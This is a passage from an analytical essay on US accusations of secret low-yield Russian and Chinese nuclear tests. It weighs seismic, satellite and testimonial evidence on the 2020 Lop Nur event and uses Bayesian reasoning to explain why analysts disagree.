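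| Edition | Claim about earlier years | Claim about the most recent year |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Russia "probably conducted nuclear weapons-related tests" between 1995 and 2018 | None separate from that range |
| 2020 | Some activities since 1996 failed to meet the zero-yield standard | Washington does not know "how many, if any," supercritical experiments Russia conducted in 2019 |
| 2022 | Same finding | Concerns remain about Russia's testing practices |
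| 2024 | Russia had "previously identified adherence issues" | Russia's lack of transparency is a concern |
| 2025 | Earlier reports had assessed that Russia conducted supercritical tests | No new developments in 2024 |

The department was therefore fairly confident about the past, but from 2020 it made no firm claim about the present. It also changed its wording in 2020, referring to "experiments" that had created nuclear yield. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a permitted subcritical experiment can also release a little fission energy. The accusation rests on the separate finding about supercritical tests.

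Since the CTBT is not in force, the department judged Russia mainly against the voluntary testing moratorium that Moscow renewed in 1996. The department also raised the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which has been in force since 1990. That treaty limits underground tests to 150 kilotonnes and requires Russia and the United States to notify each other of planned tests, so an unannounced supercritical test of any size might breach it.

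No 2026 edition appears to be public. In November 2025 Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said the CIA had confirmed to him its assessment that Russia and China had both conducted supercritical tests, and that these tests were "not historic". That claim goes well beyond the State Department's report of seven months earlier. Cotton had opposed the treaty for years. In March 2019, before Ashley spoke, he and three other senators asked President Trump whether he would consider withdrawing the American signature.

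On 6 February 2026 DiNanno, by then an under secretary of state, cited Russian violations as a reason to resume American tests (The Washington Times, 2026). Later that month Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, alleged that both Russia and China had carried out low-yield tests in recent years. TASS's account of his remarks gives only one date, for a Chinese test.

### Why outsiders have nothing to measure

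Past Russian practice limited hydronuclear tests, which go just past criticality, to 100 kilograms of TNT equivalent. Using the National Research Council's formula for Novaya Zemlya, with the slope of 1.0 that the committee preferred for tiny explosions:

mb = 4.30 + log₁₀(0.0001) = 0.3

A two-kilogram test would have a seismic magnitude of about −1.4. The committee estimated that monitors could detect explosions at that site as small as 5 to 15 tonnes, or magnitudes of about 2.0 to 2.5. The waves from a 100-kilogram explosion would be at least 50 times too weak to detect, even if it went off in direct contact with the rock.

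A strong container would weaken the waves further and trap the xenon that might otherwise prove fission. It could hide even somewhat larger explosions. According to Schneider, a former Pentagon official who favours renewed American testing, a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study concluded that Russia might test a 10-ton weapon inside a steel or composite container without any ground shock. Even with a closer station, analysts would still have to separate the nuclear yield from the blast of the chemical explosives, which can be larger.

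The lack of detections by monitoring stations is therefore not evidence for either side. Vladimir Shamanov, who headed the defence committee of Russia's lower house of parliament, dismissed Ashley's charge by saying that nuclear tests "cannot be carried out secretly", The Moscow Times (2019) reported. Tests this small can be. TASS has also claimed that the CTBTO confirmed Russia's compliance, but the organisation's stations could not support that conclusion. The Russian analyst Andrei Baklitskiy (2019) acknowledged in *Invisible Explosions* that such tests are very hard to verify.

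Satellite pictures are of limited help because permitted experiments look much the same from above as banned ones, as the Kara Sea affair showed. Ashley also said that Russia had set up its facilities to operate beyond what zero yield would require, which might be better evidence. If American intelligence knew, for example, that a container could withstand far more energy than its chemical charge would release, that would suggest its builders expected some nuclear yield. But they might instead have wanted a safety margin, and Ashley gave no details.

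### What Russian weapons officials have said

The accusers' best public evidence comes from Russians. Schneider quotes Viktor Mikhailov, the former atomic energy minister, as saying in April 1999 that Russia would conduct hydronuclear experiments at its test site "where there is practically no release of nuclear energy". Russian weapons designers reported in a 2000 book that many hydrodynamic and hydronuclear experiments had taken place on Novaya Zemlya since 1994. Declassified CIA reports from the late 1990s describe Mikhailov's efforts to have such experiments accepted under the CTBT. Mikhailov thought these experiments were far more useful for weapons development than subcritical ones.

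The most direct statement is attributed to Georgy Rykovanov, then director of the weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk. In November 2003 he reportedly told his hosts at Livermore that Russia was carrying out hydronuclear experiments at yields too low to detect. Russia had ratified the treaty by then, so the remark, if reported accurately, would be close to an admission. Schneider relies on a second-hand account of it.

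The other statements are harder to use because of their dates. A retired Russian general, Vladimir Belous, wrote in 2011 that hydronuclear tests with a total yield of 10 kilograms took place in 1994 and 1995, before Russia signed the treaty. The designers' book covers the same years as well as later ones. Mikhailov's phrase "practically no release" could describe a tiny self-sustaining chain reaction or the absence of one. All of this evidence is more than 15 years older than the charge that Ashley made in the present tense.

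Schneider also cites a bipartisan commission on American nuclear strategy, which reported in 2009 that Russia was apparently conducting low-yield tests. But Kimball points out that only the commission's Republican appointees endorsed that section.

### Old intelligence or new?

Kimball (2019), in *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*, based his case on an abrupt change in the official view. In December 2015 Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told a congressional committee that in this century only North Korea had conducted weapons tests that produced nuclear yield. Less than four years later, the department reported probable Russian tests during a period that included the years she had described. It had either learned something new about those years or reinterpreted what it already knew.

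A change in how the evidence was interpreted is plausible, because the dispute inside the intelligence agencies is old. In 2001 The New York Times reported that some officials had concluded Russia was lying and setting off small nuclear blasts. Exchange Monitor (2019), a trade publication, quoted Jeffrey Lewis as writing that people in the agencies had been making this argument for more than two decades.

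Kimball attributes the change partly to political appointees who wanted to undermine the treaty. That doesn't explain why the Biden administration, which supported the treaty, repeated the finding in 2022. Its officials had access to the classified annex and no obvious reason to keep a charge they thought baseless. The repeated finding is the best reason to take the accusation seriously, although it doesn't show how large, recent or frequent any tests were.

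### What Russia would gain

Ashley argued that tests above zero yield give designers more confidence that their weapons will work. Schneider quotes John Foster, a former director of Livermore, who said in 2016 that tests below one ton could give high confidence in how weapons perform at low yield. The 2002 academy study also concluded that Russia could develop a 10-ton weapon with hydronuclear tests alone.

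Kimball replied that conventional bombs could do the same job as such a weapon with less damage to the surroundings. He cited a 1995 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, on hydronuclear tests with yields below four pounds of TNT. Designers can do these tests only after changing the weapon's first stage so much that its implosion no longer resembles the real one. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, thought that any Russian tests would probably concern safety and reliability, and he did not consider them militarily significant.

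Schneider also points to Russian press reports of a new warhead that weighs 100 kilograms and yields about 100 kilotonnes. He thinks such an improvement would require nuclear testing, while Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks Russia could achieve it without testing. But even if Schneider is right, experiments with yields of a few kilograms would not be enough, because the National Research Council expected such a warhead to need tests of multiple kilotonnes.

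The State Department said in its 2022 compliance report that the suspected activities had improved Russian weapons "regardless of whether" they were consistent with zero yield, so such improvements are weak evidence of a violation.

### Did Russia accept zero yield?

Russia denied the charge from the start. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called it "a crude provocation", and on 12 June 2019 his ministry said that Russia was fully complying with the treaty and its own moratorium. After the DIA's second statement, the ministry called the accusations a cover for American plans to leave the treaty, according to Press TV's *Russia slams latest US nuke test allegations as 'unfounded', 'cover up'* (2019). In April 2020 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov repeated the denial and suggested that the United States might be preparing its test site in Nevada.

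These denials would mean little if Russia thought the treaty allowed small chain reactions. Ashley said at the Hudson Institute that Russia had not affirmed the zero-yield language. The Heritage Foundation's *Russia Likely Conducting Low-Yield Nuclear-Weapons Tests, Intel Chief Says* (2019) also treats the suspected tests as a sign that Russia understands the treaty differently.

The negotiating record contradicts this. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, addressed critics' doubts about whether Russia had agreed to ban hydronuclear experiments when he testified under oath in October 1999. His answer was "a categorical 'yes.'" Kimball adds that when the Russian parliament considered ratification in 2000, officials there said the treaty banned such experiments regardless of the energy released. In a 2017 article with the head of the CTBTO, Ryabkov wrote that the ban covered explosions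 "whatever the yield". When Kimball asked Ashley about this article at the Hudson event, Ashley said he had not read it.

In June 2019 the CTBTO (2019) published a statement by its Group of Eminent Persons, which promotes the treaty's entry into force. The group said that all signatories shared the zero-yield understanding, but gave no view on what Russia had done.

Ashley offered one piece of evidence on the other side, saying that Russia and China had weakened a joint statement by the five recognised nuclear powers that would have affirmed a uniform understanding of zero yield. Together with Mikhailov's arguments in the 1990s, this suggests that some in Moscow wanted to keep the limits vague, but it doesn't cancel the earlier commitments. Morrison objected that Russia had also claimed to comply with a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the United States found it had violated. He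 was right that public promises do not prove compliance. But if Russia has carried out supercritical experiments since it signed the CTBT, it cannot easily excuse them as a difference of interpretation.

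## What happened near Lop Nur on 22 June 2020?

The United States gave more detail when it accused China than when it accused Russia. In February 2026 American officials said that China had set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, its old test site in the Xinjiang desert. They gave the time, the magnitude and the seismic station that had recorded it. Other analysts soon found the same tremor but couldn't tell whether it came from a nuclear device, ordinary explosives or an earthquake. The public evidence is still consistent with all three.

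### From "concerns" to a date

American complaints about Lop Nur became specific in August 2019, when the State Department wrote in its compliance report that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", as Liang reports. That phrase covers both permitted and banned experiments, and the department expressed "concerns" without finding a violation.

According to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026), an article on a defence news site, the department based its concerns in the June 2020 edition on extensive digging at Lop Nur, the use of chambers to contain explosions, and possible preparations to work there all year. The department also complained of secrecy and said China had frequently blocked data from the IMS stations on its territory. The blocked data are hard to excuse, but the rest would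 also fit permitted subcritical experiments.

The department did not mention Chinese testing in its April 2025 report, and neither did the Pentagon in its December 2025 report on China's forces. The CIA had apparently reached its conclusion before the Pentagon's report, judging by what Senator Cotton said in November 2025. American officials haven't explained when they decided that the June 2020 event was one of the tests.

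On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed negotiating body in Geneva, that China had carried out nuclear explosions, "including preparing for tests" meant to yield hundreds of tons. His speech is in the Conference's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). His wording does not separate completed tests from planned ones, and the only test he dated was on 22 June 2020. He added that the Chinese army had used decoupling to hide its explosions "because it recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". No seismic record could show what the army recognised, so that claim must come from other intelligence or from inference.

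Christopher Yeaw gave the technical details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, where Ashley had accused Russia seven years earlier. He said the station at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan had detected a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC (Hudson Institute, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw*, 2026). Yeaw, a nuclear engineer, said he had examined the data himself and saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion. When Michael Gordon of The Wall Street Journal asked whether China had already tested at yields of hundreds of tons, Yeaw said he had nothing to add.

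China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said Washington was inventing a pretext for its own tests, which President Trump had ordered the previous October. Twelve days later, China's ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, told the conference that China had "never" violated the treaty, according to the Associated Press's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

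If China reads the treaty as permitting tiny chain reactions, it could sincerely deny a very small test, but not one of a hundred tonnes or more. So the size of the event matters for judging both the accusation and China's denial.

### Two tremors in two places

On the day of Yeaw's talk, the CTBTO responded that its stations had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, near 40.65° N, 89.22° E and 41.08° N, 89.63° E (CTBTO, 2026). Robert Floyd wrote that both were far below the size at which the IMS can identify an explosion, and that no one could confidently assess their cause from these data alone. Eleven days earlier he had said that the network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. The two statements are compatible, because a signal can be visible to an analyst who knows which minute to check and still be too weak to identify.

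The two locations are about 59 kilometres apart, 48 kilometres north to south and 35 east to west. If an explosion made a cavity collapse, both signals must have come from the same spot, so at least one of the locations must be wrong by about 30 kilometres or more.

An error of that size is plausible for a weak signal at a distant station. Makanchi has an array, a group of sensors spread over several kilometres. The gap between the P and S waves gives the distance to the source, as in the Kara Sea case, and the order in which the waves reach the individual sensors gives the direction. From Makanchi, at about 46.8° N, 82.3° E, the CTBTO's two points are 881 and 865 kilometres away but almost four degrees apart in direction. At that range, an error of one degree shifts the estimated source by 15 kilometres. If the CTBTO relied mainly on this station, small errors in direction could therefore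 explain most of the gap between the two points. The CTBTO's statement doesn't name the stations it used or give error ellipses.

The timing also suggests that the two events were related. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports 30 weak events in three days in an area of about 580,000 square kilometres around the site. At ten events a day, the chance that an unrelated event anywhere in that area would follow the first within 12 seconds is about 1 in 700. Even if the true rate is several times higher, coincidence is unlikely.

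Closely spaced jolts can come from earthquakes as well as from an explosion and a collapse, according to Richard Stone's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* in Science. In the Kara Sea, one reason to think a tremor was an earthquake was that a second came from the same place, although four hours later.

Philipp Rombach of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a think tank in Berlin, is the strongest supporter of the collapse explanation. In *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, Rombach (2026) writes that an explosion in a cavern followed by its collapse is precisely what the Makanchi station recorded. He also places the event beneath the test site. Both claims are firmer than the CTBTO's data justify. The collapse explanation requires a location error that would also prevent anyone from tying the tremor to a particular tunnel.

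Earthquake catalogues put China's largest underground test, in May 1992, at about 41.6° N, 88.8° E. The CTBTO's two published locations are roughly 90 and 110 kilometres from there. Those distances don't show whether China was responsible, because the test site covers a very large area and the locations are too uncertain. In 1997, a similar distance from Novaya Zemlya was enough to clear Russia of suspicion over a tremor, because stations in several directions had located it well.

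A collapse after 12 seconds would also be evidence against very effective decoupling. A cavity muffles an explosion best when its walls flex without cracking, and walls that collapsed within seconds had probably been stressed well beyond that point.

### How large was it?

The National Research Council's formula for Lop Nur gives the yield of a well-coupled explosion:

2.75 = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

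The logarithm is −2.27, so Y is 0.0054 kilotonnes, or about 5 tonnes. The committee's steeper slope for small events raises the figure to about 20 tonnes. For an explosion in a cavity, both figures must be multiplied by the decoupling factor:

| Decoupling factor | Yield with slope 0.75 | Yield with slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully coupled) | 5 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| 10 (tunnel-shaped cavity) | 54 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
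| 20 (low estimate for hard rock) | 110 tonnes | 400 tonnes |
| 40 (high estimate for hard rock) | 220 tonnes | 800 tonnes |
| 70 (best measured, in salt) | 380 tonnes | 1,400 tonnes |

The magnitude is uncertain because it comes from one station. In the Kara Sea case, the first estimate was 0.65 too high. An error of 0.3 in either direction would multiply or divide the first column by 2.5 and the second by 2, so a fully coupled explosion might have had a yield from about 2 to 40 tonnes.

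Other estimates fall within these ranges. Rombach reports that the State Department put the yield at 10 tons without decoupling, and he multiplies this by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons with decoupling. Ben Dando, head of seismology at NORSAR, says in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) that the magnitude would correspond to perhaps tens of tons, or to hundreds of tons or even a kilotonne in a large cavity. Yeaw said the yield was "impossible to tell" without knowing the decoupling factor.

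The decoupling factor depends partly on the rock. Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), say that the site is built into a salt lake and therefore suits decoupling. But according to Liang, China carried out its known tests there in granite or other types of rock. The bottom row of the table would apply only if China had found a thick bed of salt and dug its cavity there. The factor also depends on the shape of the cavity. A tunnel is easier to dig than a sphere, but Kitov reports that chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities achieved factors of only about 5 to 10.

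Rombach argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical charges in permitted weapons experiments are much smaller. This reasoning is circular. The yield reaches hundreds of tons only if someone muffled the explosion in a large cavity, and the main reason to believe that is the accusation of a hidden nuclear test. Without the cavity, a few tonnes to a few tens of tonnes of ordinary explosive would be enough to produce the same tremor.

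### The case for a test

Yeaw's case for an explosion has real support. He said the signal did not match an earthquake, and explained in Geneva on 23 February that the judgement was based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. This is the standard method for small events, and the US government probably has more of these recordings than any outside group. NORSAR, which has no stake in the accusation, independently found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 09:18 and reported strong P waves relative to S waves, as an explosion would produce.

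Yeaw also ruled out mining, saying that the Makanchi recording showed a single shot. Quarries and open-pit mines usually fire their charges in rows with short delays between them (ripple firing), which leaves a recognisable pattern in the seismic waves. If he is right, mining is much less likely, though it is the most common innocent cause of explosions this size. Few civilian users have a reason to fire several tonnes of explosive at once near a remote military test site.

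A single explosion near Lop Nur would therefore probably be the work of the Chinese weapons programme or armed forces, but it might not be nuclear. Rodgers and Bermudez mention that the US Department of Energy set off a series of conventional explosions between 2021 and 2023 to learn what a muffled nuclear test looks like to monitors. China could have done something similar in 2020 without breaking any commitment.

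Yeaw said it was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs" that the test was supercritical. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a chemical explosion of the same strength moves the ground in the same way and so produces the same seismic waves. He could infer a chain reaction only by first assuming that the explosion was too large for any chemical charge, which again requires a decoupling factor that nobody has measured.

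The US government may have better evidence of a nuclear explosion than a seismogram. *Science* lists what might expose a low-yield test: pictures of a containment vessel before crews installed it, intercepted conversations between weapons scientists, or radioactive gas collected by the American Constant Phoenix aircraft. Officials have not said whether they have any of these for June 2020. When a Japanese reporter asked Yeaw whether the conclusion rested more on circumstantial evidence than on internal intelligence, he declined to add to what he had already said.

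Some details suggest that the United States has evidence beyond the tremor, which could not have revealed them on its own. DiNanno described Chinese motives, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that US intelligence links the test to tactical weapons and to missiles that carry several warheads (FDD, 2026). Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Brumfiel that he took the claims seriously partly because secret intelligence might support them. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, though outsiders cannot check the intelligence.

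### What seismologists could and could not confirm

NORSAR agreed with Yeaw about the waves but not about his conclusion. In a 19 February statement quoted by Liang, it said that it could not determine the location precisely and "cannot confirm or refute the allegation". Dando told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and came from a single station, and that a natural event was still possible.

The 12-second gap makes the recording harder to interpret. From a source 870 kilometres away, S waves arrive almost a minute and a half after P waves. The waves from the second event therefore reached Makanchi while those from the first were still arriving, so analysts have to separate two weak signals before they can measure the P/S ratio of either. At the Hudson Institute, Yeaw didn't mention a second event or say how the US government had dealt with the overlap.

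The Australian physicist Christopher Wright was more sceptical than NORSAR, although he had argued for a nuclear explosion in both the Vela and North Korean cases. He told *Science* that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused the shaking. He thought nothing the US government had revealed about the signal was unique to an explosion, a nuclear device or the Chinese test site.

The many natural earthquakes around Lop Nur add to the difficulty, as does the lack of recordings from several stations, according to *Not My Fault*, a newspaper column by an American geologist (Dengler, 2026). Analysts had better data for a magnitude 4.8 tremor near the site on 27 February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared the tremor's waves at stations across Central Asia with those of earlier earthquakes and historical nuclear tests, and found them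 more like those of the earthquakes. But the waves were about 110 times larger than those of a magnitude 2.75 event, so analysts had clear recordings from many directions.

Kitov searched the IMS recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 using template matching, the method that Schaff and colleagues had used on the North Korean records. He took 76 events from the CTBTO's catalogue as templates and looked for weaker signals of similar shape. The standard catalogue listed only one event in the area for those days, and he estimated that it reliably includes only events above about magnitude 4. His search produced 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June.

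Twenty of the 30 events fell between 6:00 and 15:00. An even spread over the day would have put about 11 in that period, and Kitov took the excess as a sign that most of the events came from open-pit mines and other industry. He doesn't say whether the times are local. If they are UTC, like the one event time he gives in full, the period runs from 14:00 to 23:00 in Beijing, which fits a working day less well.

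His paper therefore shows that weak tremors were common in the wider region, but it doesn't settle what happened at 09:18. Kitov knew only the date, from news reports, and he doesn't say whether any of his events matches the American one. At distances of several hundred kilometres, a template detects only events within several kilometres of its own source, so his 76 templates left most of the area uncovered. The catalogue he drew them from begins in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so none of them was a recording of a known Chinese nuclear explosion. The events he found were mostly at places already known for earthquakes or industry, and his software identified them without the analyst review that the CTBTO requires.

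### Satellite pictures

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area, where China reportedly carried out underground tests of less than 10 kilotonnes before its moratorium. The images date from 26 March and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test, and the analysts saw no significant activity or change between them. They warned that China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or in these tunnels without leaving signs visible to satellites.

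The pictures would be a poor check even if the analysts had chosen the right tunnel. Kitov estimates that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide an explosion of about one kilotonne. The volume needed is proportional to the yield, so hiding 220 tonnes would take a radius of about 12 metres, which means digging out some 7,400 cubic metres of rock. That much spoil might be visible from above. But crews would have dug it out before the test, perhaps long before March 2020, so pictures taken just before and just after the test would look the same. Comparing spoil heaps over several earlier years would be more useful.

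The same study also searched public earthquake databases and found nothing at Lop Nur, but it found a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away and 10 kilometres deep, at 18:38 local time. This is evidently the one event in the CTBTO's catalogue, listed at 10:38 UTC, 80 minutes after the suspected test. Kitov considered it too strong for anyone to mistake for the suspected test.

Later images show China expanding the site. In *China quietly rebuilds secretive base for nuclear tests*, Broad, Buckley and Corum describe a new vertical shaft that is probably at least a third of a mile (about 540 metres) deep. Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst, told *Science* that two shafts dug in the past few years were "most likely" for tests with a nuclear yield. The shafts are relevant to DiNanno's claim that China is preparing tests of hundreds of tons, because a subcritical experiment would not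 normally need such a deep shaft. They have little bearing on what happened in June 2020, and a state can prepare to test without having decided to.

### What a test would have been for

China has a stronger motive to test than the United States or Russia, because it has only 45 acknowledged tests and is expanding its arsenal quickly. Rombach thinks the most plausible purpose was to collect data for new tactical warheads of less than a kilotonne, which would give China more options in a war over Taiwan. Tests of 100 to 400 tonnes would be useful for that. If the yield was nearer 5 or 20 tonnes, China would have learned much less, though it could still have checked a warhead's safety or refined a simple low-yield design.

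Rombach rejects a safety test as the explanation because a yield of 200 to 400 tons would be far too large for one, but that is true only if the test goes as planned. Rodgers and Bermudez note that an American safety experiment in December 1957, Coulomb-C, unexpectedly produced 500 tons and forced the evacuation of a large part of the Nevada site. They consider a similar accident possible in China. Rombach allows for an accident only if June 2020 was an isolated event, whereas American officials allege a series of tests.

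Rombach also argues that if China doesn't answer transparently, there will be strong grounds for concluding that it tested, though he acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive. China's silence is weaker evidence than that, because China kept its test site secret long before this accusation and would have military reasons to withhold its records of a permitted experiment too. Silence would count more against an earthquake, because China could release recordings of one from its civilian seismic stations without exposing any weapons work.

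## Why do people read the same weak signal differently?

Christopher Yeaw concluded that the tremor of 22 June 2020 was a nuclear explosion. The seismologists at NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute that, and the physicist Christopher Wright thought a few tons of ordinary explosive could have caused it. They could disagree this much without anyone misreading the seismogram. A weak signal should change a careful person's belief only a little, so the conclusion depends heavily on what that person thought beforehand.

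### Bayes' rule and two careful analysts

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if there was a test, divided by the probability of seeing it if there was not. A ratio above 1 supports a test, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

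Suppose a recording has a feature that is four times as likely to appear in a recording of a test as in a recording of anything else. (All numbers here are invented.) Anna remembers how often suspicious tremors have turned out to be earthquakes, so she starts by giving a test a 5 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19, or about 17 percent. Boris has studied the suspected state's weapons programme and thinks it needs test data, so he starts at 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 4 gives 12 to 7, or about 63 percent. Both calculated correctly from the same recording, but Anna still thinks a test is unlikely and Boris thinks it more likely than not.

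Anna and Boris would agree only if they had much stronger evidence. To reach 95 percent confidence, Boris needs a likelihood ratio of about 44 and Anna needs 361. Fresh fission products that matched the time and place of a tremor might provide a likelihood ratio that large, but a P/S ratio measured at one distant station could not.

Analysts can also disagree about the likelihood ratio because it depends on the mix of non-nuclear events they assume. Suppose a high P/S ratio appears in 80 percent of nuclear tests, 80 percent of chemical explosions and 10 percent of earthquakes. If one in seven non-nuclear events is a chemical explosion, 20 percent of non-nuclear events show the feature and the likelihood ratio is 4. If half are chemical explosions, 45 percent show it and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.8. Anna would then end at 9 percent and Boris at 43 percent. This is roughly how Wright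 and Yeaw differ, since Yeaw mainly compared the tremor with earthquakes and mine blasts, while Wright had a single chemical explosion in mind.

The starting belief must also be about the event, not the country. Someone could reasonably think China has probably carried out a secret test since 1996 and still doubt that a particular tremor was one.

### Searching the records after a tip

An informant's tip or an intercepted message is a good reason to start with a higher probability that a test took place. But if analysts then search the seismic records for a matching event, they will usually find one, because small tremors are common.

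Kitov's search of the region around Lop Nur found about ten weak events a day over an area of 580,000 square kilometres. At that rate, the chance of at least one event is 0.7 percent in any given minute, 34 percent in any given hour and more than 99.9 percent in any given day. A tip that named only the date of 22 June would almost certainly have matched some tremor in the region whether or not China had tested, but a chance match would have been unlikely if the tip named 09:18. Searching closer to the test site would also produce fewer accidental matches. DiNanno and Yeaw have not explained whether the intelligence or the tremor came first, or how precise any tip was, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the match is as evidence of a test.

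Analysts can protect themselves by fixing the dates, area and criteria before they look, and by running the same search on ordinary days. If one ordinary day in four produces an equally good match, the match's likelihood ratio is at most 4. Schaff and colleagues came close to this procedure in the North Korean case by searching only the five days De Geer had named.

### Counting one clue several times

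If two clues are independent and each is four times as likely with a test as without one, together they are 16 times as likely. They would raise Anna's estimate of the probability of a test to 46 percent and Boris's to 87 percent. But if the second clue merely repeats the first, the two together are still only four times as likely, and Boris should have stayed at 63 percent.

Clues about a suspected test often share a source or an explanation. The magnitude of the June 2020 tremor, its strong P waves and its resemblance to a single shot all come from the recording at Makanchi, so the overlap of two signals there could distort all three. Digging, containment chambers and preparations for year-round work at Lop Nur are all signs of an active programme of experiments, which could be legal. Once an analyst knows that the programme is active, each further sign of activity adds little evidence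 of a secret test. The clues in the Vela case are more independent, because a faulty light sensor could not explain the radioactive iodine found in sheep thyroids.

Agreement among officials can be misleading for the same reason. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, argues that authorised members of Congress have not disputed the intelligence assessments, which suggests that the agencies reached them with high confidence. But this silence is weak evidence, because members of Congress mostly see what the agencies show them, and secrecy rules limit what they can say in public. The analysis also accepts that the agencies might have misread incomplete data, or mistaken a conventional explosion or a permitted experiment for a test.

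### When missing evidence counts

Missing evidence counts much against a charge only if a real test would probably have produced it. Suppose monitors detect 90 percent of tests of the alleged size. They would miss one test in ten, so the likelihood ratio for no detection is about 0.1, and Boris should lower his estimate from 30 percent to about 4 percent. If they detect only 1 percent of such tests, his estimate should stay at almost 30 percent.

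The lack of any sign of ships or drilling equipment was strong evidence against a test in the Kara Sea, because nobody could have placed a bomb under 400 metres of water without them. In North Korea, the lack of a tremor on the suspected days made a 200-tonne explosion hard to believe, but a muffled one of a few tens of tonnes was still possible. The lack of a tremor is no evidence either way about the alleged Russian experiments, which would have been far too weak for distant stations to record. The lack of any published report of radioactive gas from Lop Nur is only weak evidence against a test there, because a well-contained explosion may not leak.

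Defenders of an accused state are wrong to treat silence from the monitors as proof of innocence. In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a November 2026 interview about the American charge against China, Chernenko suggested to Robert Floyd that the monitors would have told the world if anyone had tested. Floyd answered that this holds for explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. He expects the network to become more sensitive but said that it will never detect yields close to zero, because it was not designed to.

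Accusers make the opposite mistake when they treat a missing signal as a sign that someone hid it. If a detection would make an analyst more suspicious, the lack of one must make them less suspicious, because their possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to their starting belief. Suppose monitors detect half of all tests of some size and never raise a false alarm. Boris, who starts out 30 percent sure that a test took place, has a 15 percent chance of seeing a detection, which would make him certain. The other 85 percent of the time he sees nothing, and his belief should fall to about 18 percent.

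The weakness of the June 2020 tremor is not evidence of decoupling, because a small chemical blast or earthquake would have looked just as weak. States do hide things, though, and direct signs of hiding are good evidence. Photographs of a cavity under construction would support DiNanno's claim. So would gaps in the data from Chinese monitoring stations, if they were more common during suspected tests than on ordinary days.

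### Two positions on the test ban

People also disagree about what to do with a doubtful charge, and two positions have dominated that argument since the 1990s.

Yeaw argues that a ban nobody can verify at low yields rewards the states that cheat. At the Hudson Institute he quoted the late nuclear scientist C. Paul Robinson, who warned that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it kept to zero yield while its adversaries did not. Yeaw said that "that's exactly what's happening", according to The Washington Times (2026). He argued that secret supercritical tests contribute directly to the shorter-range nuclear forces that Russia and China are expanding. DiNanno used the same phrase in the Senate in March 2026.

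Daryl Kimball thinks unproven charges of secret testing damage a ban that still works. In October remarks published as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), he said that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations against China and Russia and that the civilian data on the June 2020 event were inconclusive. He also thinks renewed American testing would be a mistake even if the charges were true, and would probably lead other states to test as well.

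Neither position depends entirely on what happened in June 2020. Kimball's advice would be the same if China had tested. If the tremor were proved to be an earthquake, Yeaw could still complain that a zero-yield ban is unverifiable, but his claim that the United States is already at a disadvantage would lose much of its support.

### What each mistake would cost

The choice between the two positions depends on how bad it is to be wrong in each direction. Acting on a suspicion makes sense when

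p × M > (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability of a violation, M is the cost of ignoring a real one and F is the cost of acting on a false charge. The condition is met when p is greater than F/(F + M). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ignoring a violation is three times as costly as acting on a false charge. The threshold is then 25 percent, and Boris should act at 63. If a false charge is three times as costly, the threshold is 75 percent and he should wait. Two people who agree completely about the seismogram can therefore still disagree about policy. The threshold also depends on the action, because a private question to the accused government costs little if the suspicion is wrong, while ending a moratorium costs a great deal.

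How valuable people think low-yield tests are matters most here. Someone who thinks they are very useful will see a stronger motive to cheat, and so start with a higher probability of cheating, and will also consider a missed violation more serious. Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute writes in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* that China might test to check that old designs still work, develop warheads for battlefield use or hypersonic gliders, make its weapons safer, or get more yield from its limited stock of nuclear material. PISM points out that China doesn't necessarily need more explosions to expand its arsenal, since it used 11 of its 45 tests to develop missile warheads of 150 to 300 kilotonnes and now has supercomputers to simulate explosions.

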